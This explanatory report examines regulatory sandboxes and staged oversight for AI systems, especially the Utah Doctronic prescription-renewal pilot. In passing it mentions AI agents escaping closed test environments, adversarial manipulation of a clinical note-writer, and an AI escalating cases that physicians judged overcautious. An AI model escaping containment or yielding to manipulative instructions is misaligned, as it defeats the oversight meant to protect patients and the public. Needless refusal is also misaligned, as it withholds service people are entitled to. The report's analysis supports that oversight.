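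The maker must also control when the model changes. If the model were switched without notice, as the housing service's was in February, hospitals would be using the new model before the maker had run any of the tests in its plan. A maker that rents its model would need a contract that fixes the version and gives enough notice to test the next one.

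## What do regulatory sandboxes do, and do they work?

A change plan covers only what a maker can describe and test beforehand. A firm that doesn't know how its product will behave with real customers, or which rules apply to it, may want to try the product under supervision first. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, opened the best-known sandbox for such trials in 2016, and many later sandboxes copied it.

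### How a firm goes through the British sandbox

Suppose a start-up wants to sell investment advice written by software. It applies to the FCA's sandbox, and the FCA checks that the product falls within its field, is new, and could benefit consumers. The start-up must also show that it needs the sandbox and is ready to test.

If the FCA accepts the firm, the two agree on a test plan that sets the number of customers, the length of the trial (usually no more than about six months) and the results that would count as success. Giving investment advice requires a licence even during a trial, so the FCA can issue a restricted one that covers only the test. It can also explain how a rule applies, waive or modify one of its own rules (but not an Act of Parliament), or state that it does not expect to take enforcement action.

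The next step is to set safeguards, which depend on what could go wrong. In early trials of automated advice, qualified human advisers checked the software's recommendations. A firm may also have to show that it can compensate customers who lose money. During the trial, the firm reports to an FCA case officer, who can ask for changes or end the trial.

At the end, the firm writes a final report. It can then apply to have the restrictions on its licence lifted, change the product, or give up. It must plan from the start for the possibility of giving up, so that customers are not left without an adviser.

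In its 2017 *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the FCA counted 146 applications to the first two rounds. It accepted 50, and 41 firms ran tests. About 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch. The FCA had picked firms that were ready for customers, which makes that rate less impressive.

### Four arrangements with the same name

People use the word "sandbox" for at least four kinds of help, and a firm that expects one may be disappointed by another.

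| Arrangement | What the firm gets | Rules during the test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | Officials' answers on how the law applies to its product | All apply | A data-protection authority reviewing a design |
| Supervised live testing | A limited trial with real customers or patients | Most apply, perhaps under a restricted licence | The FCA's trials of automated advice |
| Temporary relief | Permission to depart from particular rules | Some do not apply | Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals |
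| Technical test facility | Data, computing power or expert testers, often in a closed environment | Few matter while the system affects nobody | The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities |

A programme can combine several of these, and the FCA's offers the first three. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a sandbox where officials examine firms' new legal questions and may also supervise a trial in real conditions.

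Confusing the four can mislead the public about how safe a test is. *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report from newmoney, describes the EU's new AI sandboxes as isolated digital environments that keep an unknown system away from real infrastructure. Some tests will run in such environments, but the EU rules also allow tests on real people. Even a closed environment protects outsiders only if the system stays inside it, and AI agents have broken out of some.

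### What the EU offers

The AI Act's sandboxes combine legal advice with supervised testing. Articles 57 to 61 contain the main rules, and the Commission added detail in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. The procedure below is based on that regulation's recitals, as reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page on EU legislation. Where the recitals do not settle a point, it follows the articles of the December 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025).

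Under the draft, a provider can apply if its system is not yet on the market or in use, or if a system already in use "will be subject to substantial modification". The final regulation also admits substantially changed systems, according to newmoney. The provider of the housing-support service could therefore have applied before the January launch, or again before turning the service into an agent in October.

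Admission to a sandbox is linked to substantial modification, and on a literal reading a foreseen change is not substantial. A provider that had planned to replace its language model might therefore be refused a place to test the replacement, while one that had not planned the change could be admitted. Testing of the function that learns from caseworkers' corrections might be refused for the same reason. Sandboxes would be useful for finding out whether a change plan works in practice, so a sensible authority will look for a way to admit such cases.

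Places will be limited, so the authority also has to choose among applicants. It considers whether the firm has a real regulatory difficulty, how much officials and other firms could learn, the public benefit, and how new the system is. The draft also listed "economic viability", but the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, objected that authorities might find this impossible to judge and that the AI Act does not mention it. The final recitals refer to the maturity of the proposal and leave out viability. Small firms have priority and generally pay nothing, while the authority can charge other firms what the service costs.

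Once it has chosen a project, the authority agrees a *sandbox plan* with the provider. For the October agent, the plan might allow it to handle 500 claims in two offices and query bank records, with a caseworker approving every suspension of payments. The plan would also set out which legal duties the parties want to examine, how they will deal with serious incidents, whether the data protection authority must take part, and when the project ends. Under the draft, they can update the plan if both agree. A provider whose model supplier switches models in the second month would need to seek an update quickly, because breaching the plan's conditions is a ground for suspending the test.

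If a sandbox project includes testing in real-world conditions, the sandbox plan includes the testing plan. Providers of high-risk systems can also run such tests outside a sandbox under Article 60, for up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Article 61 sets out what participants must know before they consent. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, but reversing a decision may not undo the harm. For example, a benefits agency can quickly restore a suspended housing payment, but that doesn't help a tenant who has already lost the flat.

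Article 59 comes closest to exempting providers from a rule. It lets them reuse personal data, collected for other purposes, to develop certain systems in the public interest, subject to strict conditions. The EDPS pointed out that no such provision covers other systems in a sandbox, and asked the Commission to state that these still need an ordinary legal basis for the data they use. It also wanted sandbox authorities to consult the authorities that protect fundamental rights. The final recitals provide for involving those rights authorities "as appropriate".

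### Fines, damages and what a firm takes away

A provider that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaching the AI Act during the project. The protection also covers other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The provider remains liable for damages, so a claimant whom the agent wrongly leaves without rent money can still sue.

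The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports criticism that this liability may keep developers away. It might, but exempting providers would be worse, because the claimants would then pay for the harm, even though they did not design the test and gain little from it. An authority that wanted to attract small firms could help them buy insurance instead.

A provider leaving the sandbox receives written proof of what it did there and an exit report on what the parties learned. According to the AI Act's recitals, leaving the sandbox does not mean that the system is approved or presumed to conform to the Act. The provider must still carry out the same conformity assessment as everyone else. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that assess some products) should take the documents "positively" into account and speed up their work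 to a reasonable extent.

This is worth more to some firms than to others. A company that needs an outside body to assess a medical device may save months. The provider of the housing service does its own assessment, so it has no outside assessment to speed up. It still gets an official's view of its problems before it launches, which can be valuable.

The main danger is that buyers will mistake the exit report for a seal of quality. A vendor can truthfully advertise that a national authority supervised its system for six months, and a busy benefits agency may not ask what the authority concluded. The Regulatory Review mentions critics who think the British financial sandbox already gave an appearance of legitimacy without dealing with systemic risk. Publishing exit reports would help because buyers could read about a system's weak points. Under the draft, however, the authority can publish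 the full report only if the participant agrees. It may release non-confidential key findings without that agreement.

### One sandbox out of twenty-seven

EU countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox or join one with another country. Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, in which Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and sixteen had announced no plans. In May 2026, still only one was operating, according to the Regulatory Review. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also moved the sandbox deadline to August 2027 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

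Under the new dates, firms in a country that opens its sandbox at the last moment will not finish a real test before the first high-risk duties apply. Those duties begin in December 2027, four months after the deadline for opening a sandbox. The draft gives an authority up to three months to answer an application, so a firm that applies on the first day, 2 August, might not hear until 2 November and would then still have to negotiate its plan.

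Countries may also run their sandboxes differently. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more money than others, and that providers may choose the least demanding authority. The regulation includes common criteria, templates and mutual recognition of results to prevent this. It also allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, to run a sandbox for systems it supervises. When this provision was still a proposal, the law firm CMS described the sandbox as planned from 2028.

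### Did the British sandbox help firms?

The best quantitative evidence on any sandbox is about fundraising. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) compared the capital British firms raised before and after entering the FCA's sandbox with the capital raised by similar firms outside it. Firms that entered raised about 15% more, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about half.

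The FCA chose which firms to admit, however, and an investor might have chosen the same ones. Let *Y*<sub>1</sub> be what a firm raises if it enters the sandbox, *Y*<sub>0</sub> what it raises if it does not, and *D* = 1 for the firms that entered. A simple comparison of the two groups measures

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid D=1] + \big(E[Y_0 \mid D=1] - E[Y_0 \mid D=0]\big)$$

The first term is the sandbox's effect on the firms that entered, and the second is the difference between the two groups that would have existed anyway. If admitted firms raised £1.15 million but would have raised £1.1 million without the sandbox, and the other firms raised £1 million, comparing the two groups suggests a gain of 15%, although the sandbox added less than 5%.

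To address this problem, Cornelli and colleagues looked at changes in each firm's funding over time and compared early entrants with firms that entered later, which had passed the same selection. This accounts for lasting differences in quality between firms. It is less helpful if firms apply just when they are about to look for investors anyway, which seems likely, since a product that is ready for a trial is also ready to show to investors.

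Even if the whole 15% is real, investors may have paid more because the sandbox improved the product, shortened the wait for a licence, or meant that an official body had looked at the firm. Only the first would make customers safer, and the amount of capital raised doesn't show which reason applied. A study of customer complaints or losses would be more useful to a regulator.

Changing the rules was never one of the sandbox's main aims. The FCA judged it by the time and cost of reaching the market, access to finance, the number of new products, and whether firms built in safeguards for consumers. The sandbox may have influenced the FCA's thinking in ways that are hard to trace, but the FCA's 2017 review is mostly about firms rather than rules that the tests had shown to be wrong.

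An authority could get better evidence by admitting suitable firms by lottery. If forty applied for twenty places, it could pick twenty at random and follow all forty for some years. Firms would dislike this, but authorities already turn many of them away. The authority would need several rounds to get a clear answer, because results from twenty start-ups vary a great deal.

### Spain's twelve systems

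Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with twelve high-risk systems, at least two years before the high-risk duties apply. That is a good time to find out which requirements firms cannot understand. Spain's AI authority, AESIA, used this early experience to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, according to Marcelin.

The pilot changed the advice that Spanish firms receive but not the law, and Spain could not have changed the AI Act by itself. National authorities are supposed to send the AI Office annual reports on their sandboxes, which may inform a revision. EU legislators revised the Act in July 2026, but their stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties did not include any findings from Spain's twelve participants.

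Twelve systems are enough to show that a requirement is unclear, but not that participants go on to comply better than other firms, because the participants volunteered and the authority chose them. Spain could still learn something about this from 2028 by comparing how often inspectors find faults in participants' systems and in comparable ones.

### What the British Airlock found

The most informative pilot on AI systems that change after deployment is the AI Airlock, which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs for AI that counts as a medical device. A pilot phase with four case studies ran from April 2024 to March 2025, and a second phase followed until March 2026. Firms can discuss hypothetical cases in workshops, test their product on real or synthetic data, or use it under supervision in actual care, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *UK Medicines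 and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency AI Airlock Sandbox*.

According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the agency accepted seven of the 51 applications for the second phase. Four of the seven took part only in simulations, so for them the sandbox was a series of expert discussions about their product.

One firm, Tortus, did test in practice. Its software listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note. The question was when such a program goes from only recording to influencing the diagnosis, which could put it in a stricter legal class. The firm tried two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then alongside real consultations. One removes statements the model has made up, and it worked in both settings. The other is meant to stop users from manipulating the model with adversarial instructions. It greatly reduced out-of-scope behaviour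 in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors were not trying to manipulate the program.

This is a good argument for live testing, because a firm that had stopped after the virtual tests would not have learned that its customers rarely cause the problem it had solved.

The real notes had a different problem. Without active guardrails, about 39% of them included something outside the program's intended purpose. With guardrails, the share fell to 20%. Since the second mechanism failed, other controls probably caused this improvement. Even 20% is high, and no engineer had to change the program for its notes to go beyond that purpose. The MHRA concluded that a disclaimer does not prevent a model from producing such content.

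Tortus also reported a precision of 0.989 in real use. If that means that 98.9% of the individual statements are correct, and errors occur independently, a note with thirty statements has a chance of

$$1 - 0.989^{30} \approx 28\%$$

of containing at least one error. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and on how many a doctor would make. Clinicians in the Airlock admitted that they could not promise 99% accuracy in their own notes. Several participants preferred a measure that combines the frequency of errors with their severity.

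Another participant, Numan, offers a conversational weight-loss service. It combines blood results reviewed by a clinician, a memory of earlier conversations, and advice adapted to the user's condition. Experts at a workshop thought each feature might pass as harmless in a wellness app, but the combination looked to them like a medical device. A firm that adds one feature at a time could therefore turn its product into a medical device in law without any single addition that looks important. For this reason, the MHRA favours periodic reviews of the whole product, as CERRE does for minor updates under the AI Act. The experts also focused much less on disclaimers when they considered a concrete product than when they discussed the question in the abstract.

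These results call for caution because, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the firms carried out all the testing and analysis themselves, with the agency helping to shape the questions and methods. MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* states that firms in the pilot phase also paid for their own studies. A firm is unlikely to have invented the finding that 39% of its notes went out of scope, so the unfavourable results are fairly believable. The favourable ones, such as the precision score, need an independent check.

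An outside agency, Woodnewton, evaluated the second phase and found that participants were very satisfied. Satisfaction is a weak measure, because the firms had received free attention from their regulator. Their most consistent request, that the regulator turn the findings into clear guidance, is more informative.

After two years and eleven case studies, the Airlock had led to recommendations but no new rule. The MHRA recommended guidance on change plans, which UK law still does not formally include, and an update to its guidance on intended purpose. A separate national commission on AI in healthcare is using the findings for its advice on a new framework. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) announces a third phase, funded at £1.2 million a year until 2029, which is meant to produce actual guidance. If the programme takes seven firms a year, it will spend about £170,000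 per firm. That is a lot of money for a service to seven companies, but little if each case clears up a question for the whole industry.

### Testing without a regulator's permission in Singapore

Singapore tried something closer to a technical test facility. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by the government's digital agency, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants wanted to learn how to test a complete application, such as a hospital's document summariser, instead of the underlying language model. They were not seeking a licence or relief from a rule.

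The Foundation concluded in its May 2025 report that testers had to start with what could go wrong in the particular use, since standard benchmarks were little help in identifying this. Suitable test data rarely existed, so testers had to create it. They often had to examine the system's intermediate steps as well as its final answers. Many used a second language model to grade the answers, which saved time, but people had to check its grading.

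These lessons are useful for a system that changes, because testers can rerun one version's test set on the next. For the housing service, the test set might contain 300 old claims with unsigned letters, irregular earnings and foreign bank accounts. If the provider had run them in February, it would have seen within a day that the new model was stricter.

The pilot informed a voluntary starter kit for testing, and in July 2025 Singapore turned it into a continuing sandbox that also covers agents. No binding rule changed, but this is hardly a failure, because Singapore has no general AI law whose duties the tests could have examined. However, the organisations volunteered their own applications, so those with the most to hide presumably did not take part.

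### Should a sandbox suspend the rules?

A test in which every firm follows every rule cannot show what would happen if a rule were removed. A regulator that thinks a rule is useless could lift it for a few firms and see whether anyone is harmed. This kind of experiment is the best argument for temporarily exempting firms from rules, and also the reason people disagree so strongly about sandboxes.

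In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, which would let an AI company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from federal regulations that hindered it. The company would have to explain the benefits of its product, the risks to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce those risks. The agency responsible for each regulation would review the request, normally within 90 days, and would count as having no objection if it didn't answer. A company could ask the White House office to overturn a refusal. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total.

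Cruz argued that many regulations predate modern AI and needlessly block useful products, and that American companies need room to compete with China. He denied that the bill was a free pass, because companies would remain legally responsible for harm they caused. The White House office would also report to Congress on which regulations firms had managed without, so that Congress could repeal or amend them. On paper, this links testing to changes in the rules more strongly than any of the pilots did.

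Consumer groups, including Public Citizen, replied that the bill would experiment on the public and make safety rules optional for politically connected companies. They objected in particular to letting the White House overrule an expert agency. An agency that has lost staff could also approve waivers because nobody had time to read the applications.

The critics have the better case on the design of this bill, though not against relief in general. Ten years is too long for an experiment. An AI service would change its model many times before the last renewal, and by then the waiver might cover a product that has little in common with the one in the application. Automatic consent also makes it harder for the agency to learn from the experiment, since an agency that has not read the request will not have arranged to collect the right data.

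The absence of reported harm would also prove little. If a firm serves *n* customers and none suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 customers without an incident, it could be one in a thousand. A rule that prevents one death in every 10,000 uses would look unnecessary in such a trial. A waiver makes more sense for rules about paperwork or about who may perform a task, because the likely errors are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to correct.

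The EU is moving cautiously towards allowing exemptions from rules outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on a recommendation on sandboxes in all fields, as The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reports. The recommendation accepts temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, and calls for clear conditions on liability, an exit strategy, and procedures for ending experiments that fail or could do harm. It also calls for guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, which would have helped the pilots described above. The recommendation is not binding. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) nevertheless interprets the Commission's proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The success of that attempt will depend on whether countries repeal a rule when an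 exemption from it goes well.

### The sandbox ends and the system goes on changing

Suppose the provider of the housing service enters a sandbox with its agent. Selection takes three months and the trial six, and the exit report arrives two months later, which is the longest the draft allows. Eleven months will have passed by then, even if the parties agreed on the plan in a day. If the service changes as much in that time as it did in its first year, the exit report will be accurate for an earlier version of the system but not for the current one.

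The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls the pilot's tests only a "snapshot" of the validation that the firms still had to do. Some participants in the second phase said that a model rented from another company can change their product's behaviour without any distinct event that they could report as a change. A sandbox is no better than an ordinary approval at catching such changes if nobody notices them.

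The European draft requires little after a participant leaves the sandbox. Authorities may follow up with former participants, but only voluntarily, and mainly to evaluate the sandbox and encourage innovation. They must also answer questions from market surveillance authorities, who will ask once something has gone wrong. The written proof must state the activities completed, the legal duties examined and whether the project was finished, but it does not have to state which version of the system the parties tested.

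An authority could add the system's version to the exit report, because the required list is only a minimum. A content hash of the kind Abraham and Bucknall describe would let a buyer check whether it is getting the system that went through the trial. The report could also include the test cases and two or three signposts with triggers. For the housing agent, these might be a rate of successful appeals above 5%, or any change of the underlying model. The provider would agree to rerun the tests whenever a trigger occurred and send the authority the results. The sandbox officials, who know the system better than anyone else in government, would then learn of the February switch in the month it happened.

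## Can human review be reduced in steps as evidence builds up?

Utah is testing an AI system from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. Physicians check every renewal at first, and they are due to check fewer as evidence comes in. The stages of this approval differ mainly in how closely people supervise the product, whereas staged licensing for medicines widens the group of patients who can receive them.

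Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the pilot under a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a contract that relaxes particular state rules for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it cannot grant such an agreement without the agency that regulates the field, which here is the Division of Professional Licensing.

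### What the state agreed to overlook

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the contract the parties signed in October 2025, despite its title. It lets Doctronic's AI authorise a pharmacist to renew a prescription already written by a licensed clinician. The Division promises not to take action against this as unlawful practice, or against a clinician whose name is on the renewal but who has no direct contact with the patient. The agreement also lifts some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients.

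The relief covers only state enforcement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including inhalers, statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The system compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then either sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI, or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

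Doctronic must report monthly how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints or harm it learns of. The office or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover claims against the state bodies that arise from its work. The company also has malpractice insurance for the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. However, its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the office proposed that Doctronic delete the first clause and stop applying the cap to renewals. Even without those clauses, a patient could face a long case. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, says in Stanford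 Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought a case that raises the question.

### Three phases, with and without numbers

A physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. In the last phase, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, instead describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so this would be a far more demanding test, covering 2,250 prescriptions.

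The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for any of them. The state later added in a letter that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, but again gave no number. Utah's later agreements with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health, whose app writes first prescriptions for acne creams, do set thresholds. The Utah Department of Commerce gives those for Legion Health. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describe those for Nolla Health.

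| Pilot | Check before issue | Check after issue | Later sample | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No number |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, and no missed "hard stop" |

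A hard stop is a sign that the patient must not have the drug or needs a physician at once. Nolla also needs the office's approval before each reduction in review.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results the state released after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the escalation appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%.

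These percentages came without the number of cases, which is a serious gap because a 91% agreement rate is much less certain if it comes from 91 cases out of 100 than from 910 out of 1,000. The percentages still allow a rough estimate of what happens to 1,000 requests, assuming that a physician who called an escalation overcautious would have renewed the drug.

| | Physician content to renew | Physician wanted more first |
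|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 |

Physicians wanted more than a renewal in 258 of the 1,000 cases. The AI caught 193 of these (75%) and would have renewed the other 65 on its own. The headline rate of 91% doesn't measure the share caught, because it leaves out the escalated cases.

At launch, Doctronic claimed a much higher figure, saying that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That number comes from a study, co-authored by Doctronic's chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal depends on how a patient has done on a drug over months or years. The launch figure was therefore a poor guide to how the system would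 do on renewals, and the drop from 99% to 91% doesn't show that it got worse.

Most of the disagreements were apparently mild. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that, at about three months, Doctronic had analysed them using a published scale of medical risk, and that the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". But the company supplied these analyses, and the physicians mentioned in the agreement are mostly its own. The office's slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list an inquiry about the personnel involved and outside validation of the reported data among the improvements to the pilot, though both would have been more useful before the first results came out.

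### What agreement with physicians leaves out

The same slides also report, in the system's favour, that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. A low agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of danger. If two careful physicians differ on one renewal in ten, an AI cannot always agree with both, and a pass mark of 98% might reject a system that decides as well as they do.

A high agreement rate is also weak evidence of safety. The reviewing physician judges the case on the information the AI gathered. If the AI never asks a patient on a blood thinner about unusual bruising, the physician sees an unremarkable file and agrees. Physicians may also approve too readily because they defer to the AI or treat renewals as routine. An AI that renewed everything would agree 98% of the time with a physician who approves 98% of requests, but it would fail to flag any of the remaining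 2%.

Patient outcomes are the better test, but the pilot is not well designed to measure them. A patient who bleeds two months after a renewal will go to an emergency department and may never tell Doctronic, which only has to report harm it knows about. Three months in, the office said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. To learn whether any had occurred, somebody would have to call patients after each renewal period or check hospital records, and compare the results with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their drugs.

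### The medical board's objections

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner looks for side effects, new interactions and drugs that no longer work. Patients who keep renewing without this check can stay on unsuitable treatment for years. The board, whose role is advisory, recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

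The office and the Division refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It also invites the board to examine the data and comment on future proposals.

This was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it didn't answer the board's objection to renewals without a physician, which begin in the second phase. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its test results with the medical board, so the state could easily have told the board about the plan before the launch.

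The biggest dispute was about health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full electronic record also contains test results, diagnoses and hospital notes. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options. It could require Doctronic to obtain the full record or give the patient a free video appointment before the AI renewed any prescription. It could have Doctronic recommend these steps and write down why a patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged.

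The office chose the second option. A strict rule would exclude many people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Pharmacists and busy clinics also renew prescriptions without reading a full record. But the memo concedes that full records matter most for long-term conditions.

The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a record would matter most. This argument is weaker, because the memo's own examples of useful information involve drugs on the list: kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder for patients on certain antidepressants.

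The memo is more careful about individual drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring a set of questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. For those three, it also proposed requiring a physician's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These proposals come close to the strict rule for the riskiest drugs, and are better than one rule for all 192. HealthDay reports that the state eventually dropped two drugs.

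Outside testers also attacked the system to look for security flaws. The office's status page mentions "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage" without describing them, and concludes that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. But typical users are not the main concern in a security test. Critics worried from the start that people with addictions might manipulate the AI to obtain drugs. To prevent this, the office relies on hard stops that block controlled substances.

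### Where the pilot stands

According to the last clear official statements, from spring 2026, Doctronic's pilot was in its first phase. Nothing the state published by the autumn shows that the pilot had left that phase. The five-month results describe physicians reviewing the AI's recommendations, which fits the first phase but doesn't prove that the pilot was still in it.

The agreement ran for twelve months from the last signature, on 24 October 2025, and allowed one extension of up to a year. Searches in December 2026 found no announcement that the office had granted or refused an extension. The service began about two months after signing, so Doctronic had less than a year to collect evidence.

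Utah widened its programme in October 2026 by announcing three more clinical pilots, including Nolla's, which goes beyond renewals to first prescriptions. Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which one accepted use of AI soon leads to a much larger one. According to TechTarget, she also warned that vendors may change a tool considerably after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

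The new pilots correct some of the first one's faults. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. August AI, which will also renew prescriptions, starts with lower-risk drugs from a list of about 148. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's agreement adds clearer liability terms, better use of health records and outside evaluation.

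### How many clean cases are enough?

As with waivers from safety rules, *n* cases without a serious error still leave room for an error rate of about 3/*n*. If errors occur independently in a share *p* of renewals, this limit is the *p* at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000, physicians therefore need to review about 3,000 cases if they find no serious errors, or about 4,700 if they find one.

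| Clean cases | Where a pilot reaches this number | Error rate could still be | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | End of Nolla's first phase | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | End of Doctronic's first phase | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | End of Nolla's second phase | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | End of Doctronic's second phase | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | None of the phases with full review | 0.1% | 5% |

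The table counts one renewal per patient, so Doctronic could enter its last phase with no errors on record and still make a serious error in one out of 420 renewals. Evidence would then accumulate slowly, because at a sampling rate of 5%, physicians would check their next 3,000 renewals only after the AI had issued 60,000.

No number of error-free cases could show that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", as Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz described it. Nobody has a good figure for how often physicians make serious errors in renewals. If they make one in every 200 renewals, an AI that makes one in every 400 would be an improvement. The pilot needs that comparison before anyone can say whether a standard of 1 in 1,000 is too strict or too lenient.

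One way to set the threshold is to ask when a check stops being worth its cost. If a check costs *c*, a serious error does harm worth *h*, and the physician would catch every such error, checking pays as long as *p* is above *c*/*h*. Using the cautious estimate 3/*n* for *p*, physicians should keep checking until

$$n > \frac{3h}{c}$$

If a check costs $10 and a serious error costs $50,000, it takes 15,000 cases without a serious error before review can be reduced. If the worst likely error costs $5,000, it takes only 1,500. Acne creams can therefore move to lighter review much sooner than blood thinners. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which probably can't pay for a physician's time for long, so the company has a strong reason to want to reach the last phase early.

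A total for all drugs also hides differences between them. With 192 drugs and 250 patients, the first phase has little more than one patient per drug on average. If five of the 250 take a blood thinner and all five do well, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. (This figure comes from the full formula, because the short one is too rough for such small numbers.) Counting each class separately, as Becker's Hospital Review described, would be much more informative.

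Nolla's rule against missed hard stops covers the right cases, but they are rare. If only five of its first hundred patients have a hard stop, catching all five still leaves the same possible miss rate of up to 45%. The office could add invented patients with known hard stops to the queue. Catching the hard stops in sixty out of sixty invented patients would lower the possible miss rate to about 5% without putting anyone at risk, although invented patients may be easier to recognise than real ones.

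### When an update should restart the count

The calculation assumes that all *n* cases went through the same system. The agreement does not require Doctronic to tell the office when it changes the model, or to restart the case count when it does. Doctronic needs written approval to depart from its proposal, but the proposal already includes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" and regular updates to safety limits. The company could argue that the state approved such changes in advance, much as an EU provider can argue that it foresaw a modification.

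The office could correct part of this without a new contract, since it can request any relevant information in the monthly report, including a list of versions. Its slides mention checks for model drift and oversight throughout a model's life only as one of several ideas for long-term regulation.

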